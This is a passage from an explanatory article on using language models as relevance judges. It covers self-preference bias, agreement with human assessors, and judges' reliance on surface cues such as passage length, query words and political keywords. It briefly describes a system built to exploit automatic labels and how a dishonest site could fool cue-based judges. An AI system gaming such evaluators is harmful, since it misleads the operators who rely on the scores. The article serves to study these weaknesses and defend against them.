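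A judge almost automatically prefers its own ranking when the same model serves as the reranker. If the reranker sorts passages by score and the judge labels everything above a threshold on those scores relevant, the "relevant" passages always come first, and no other order can do better. A preference for rankings from related models is more worrying in practice, because an operator might consider a larger or smaller version of the ranker an independent judge.

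These judges still ordered dozens of older search systems much as human assessors did, with tau between 0.78 and 0.94 on one common measure. So a judge can agree well with people across many varied systems and still favour systems related to it.

### The case for model labels

People who defend model labels point out that human raters are expensive and make mistakes too. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) compared a model's labels with those of trained assessors on 3,000 query-document pairs. With one of the prompts, the assessors agreed with 94% of the model's "relevant" labels and 68% of its "not relevant" labels. These figures imply agreement on about 83% of pairs and a kappa of about 0.64.

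The same work offers a better way to address circularity. According to Balog and colleagues, the researchers chose their prompt using feedback from people who had made the searches, and the model matched this feedback much better than outside raters did. A searcher's own opinion doesn't depend on any model, so it can reveal errors that a ranker and a judge share. Microsoft's Bing, which uses the model's labels, also regularly checks them against those of trained assessors.

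*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) tested automatic labels in an evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. Human assessors were stricter than the model, but both ranked the competing systems similarly. Critics then showed that people can exploit automatic labels. According to Balog and colleagues, a system built to do so came fifth under automatic evaluation and 28th under human evaluation.

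Similar overall rankings may also not be enough for an operator, who usually has to choose between two good versions of one system. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites earlier work that found a tau of 0.8 or more across all systems, but also a study in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the best 20.

The newest studies mostly support a limited role for model labels. *NormasTCU* (2026) found that models overrate the relevance of Brazilian Portuguese documents, but that their labels may still be a stable baseline for comparing systems when the budget allows only one human annotator. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 labelled 6,554 image-text pairs for about six dollars, but missed about a third of the matches that an expert accepted. At that price, an operator can use a model to label far more items than people could, but still needs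 a small sample of human labels to measure the model's bias.

### The same verdict from different cues

A judge can also match human ratings of ordinary items by relying on cues that usually accompany quality. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of news sites with those of experts. The models often matched the experts, but the researchers suggest that the models may rely on word associations instead of reasoning from context (quoted in Bownds, 2025, *The illusion of judgment in LLMs*).

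An early version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), covers three models and 2,302 sites. The models were given the text of each home page, but no criteria, and rated the site reliable or unreliable. They agreed with 85 to 97% of the "unreliable" ratings by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They agreed less often with its "reliable" ratings, and GPT-4o mini called a third of the reliable sites unreliable. All three models wrongly called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

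The models also listed words from each page as the basis for their verdicts. For unreliable sites, these often included "Trump", "deep state" and "fake news", while "local news" was common for reliable ones. NewsGuard's experts instead look at things like whether a site corrects its errors, which may not be visible on a home page. The word lists are only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict. But if the models use such cues, a dishonest site could improve its rating by imitating a local newspaper, and a reranker that used the same cues would promote it.

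Saha and colleagues tested models' reasons more directly by asking them to mark the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles, then comparing these with the passages people had highlighted for the same queries. The models' choices often differed from people's, especially when only a short passage in a long article was relevant. Netflix compares reasons for a similar purpose, but its judge and meta-judge belong to the same model family, so they may accept the same bad reasons. Netflix reduces this risk by checking the meta-judge against human raters.

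An operator can also change a suspected cue while keeping the substance the same. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) did this with search results and found that labels changed with the length of a passage even when its meaning stayed the same. Words copied from the query also strongly influenced the labels. A weekly sample of live content may contain too few such cases to reveal the problem, so an operator would have to write them, as Netflix's experts did for some examples in their first benchmark.
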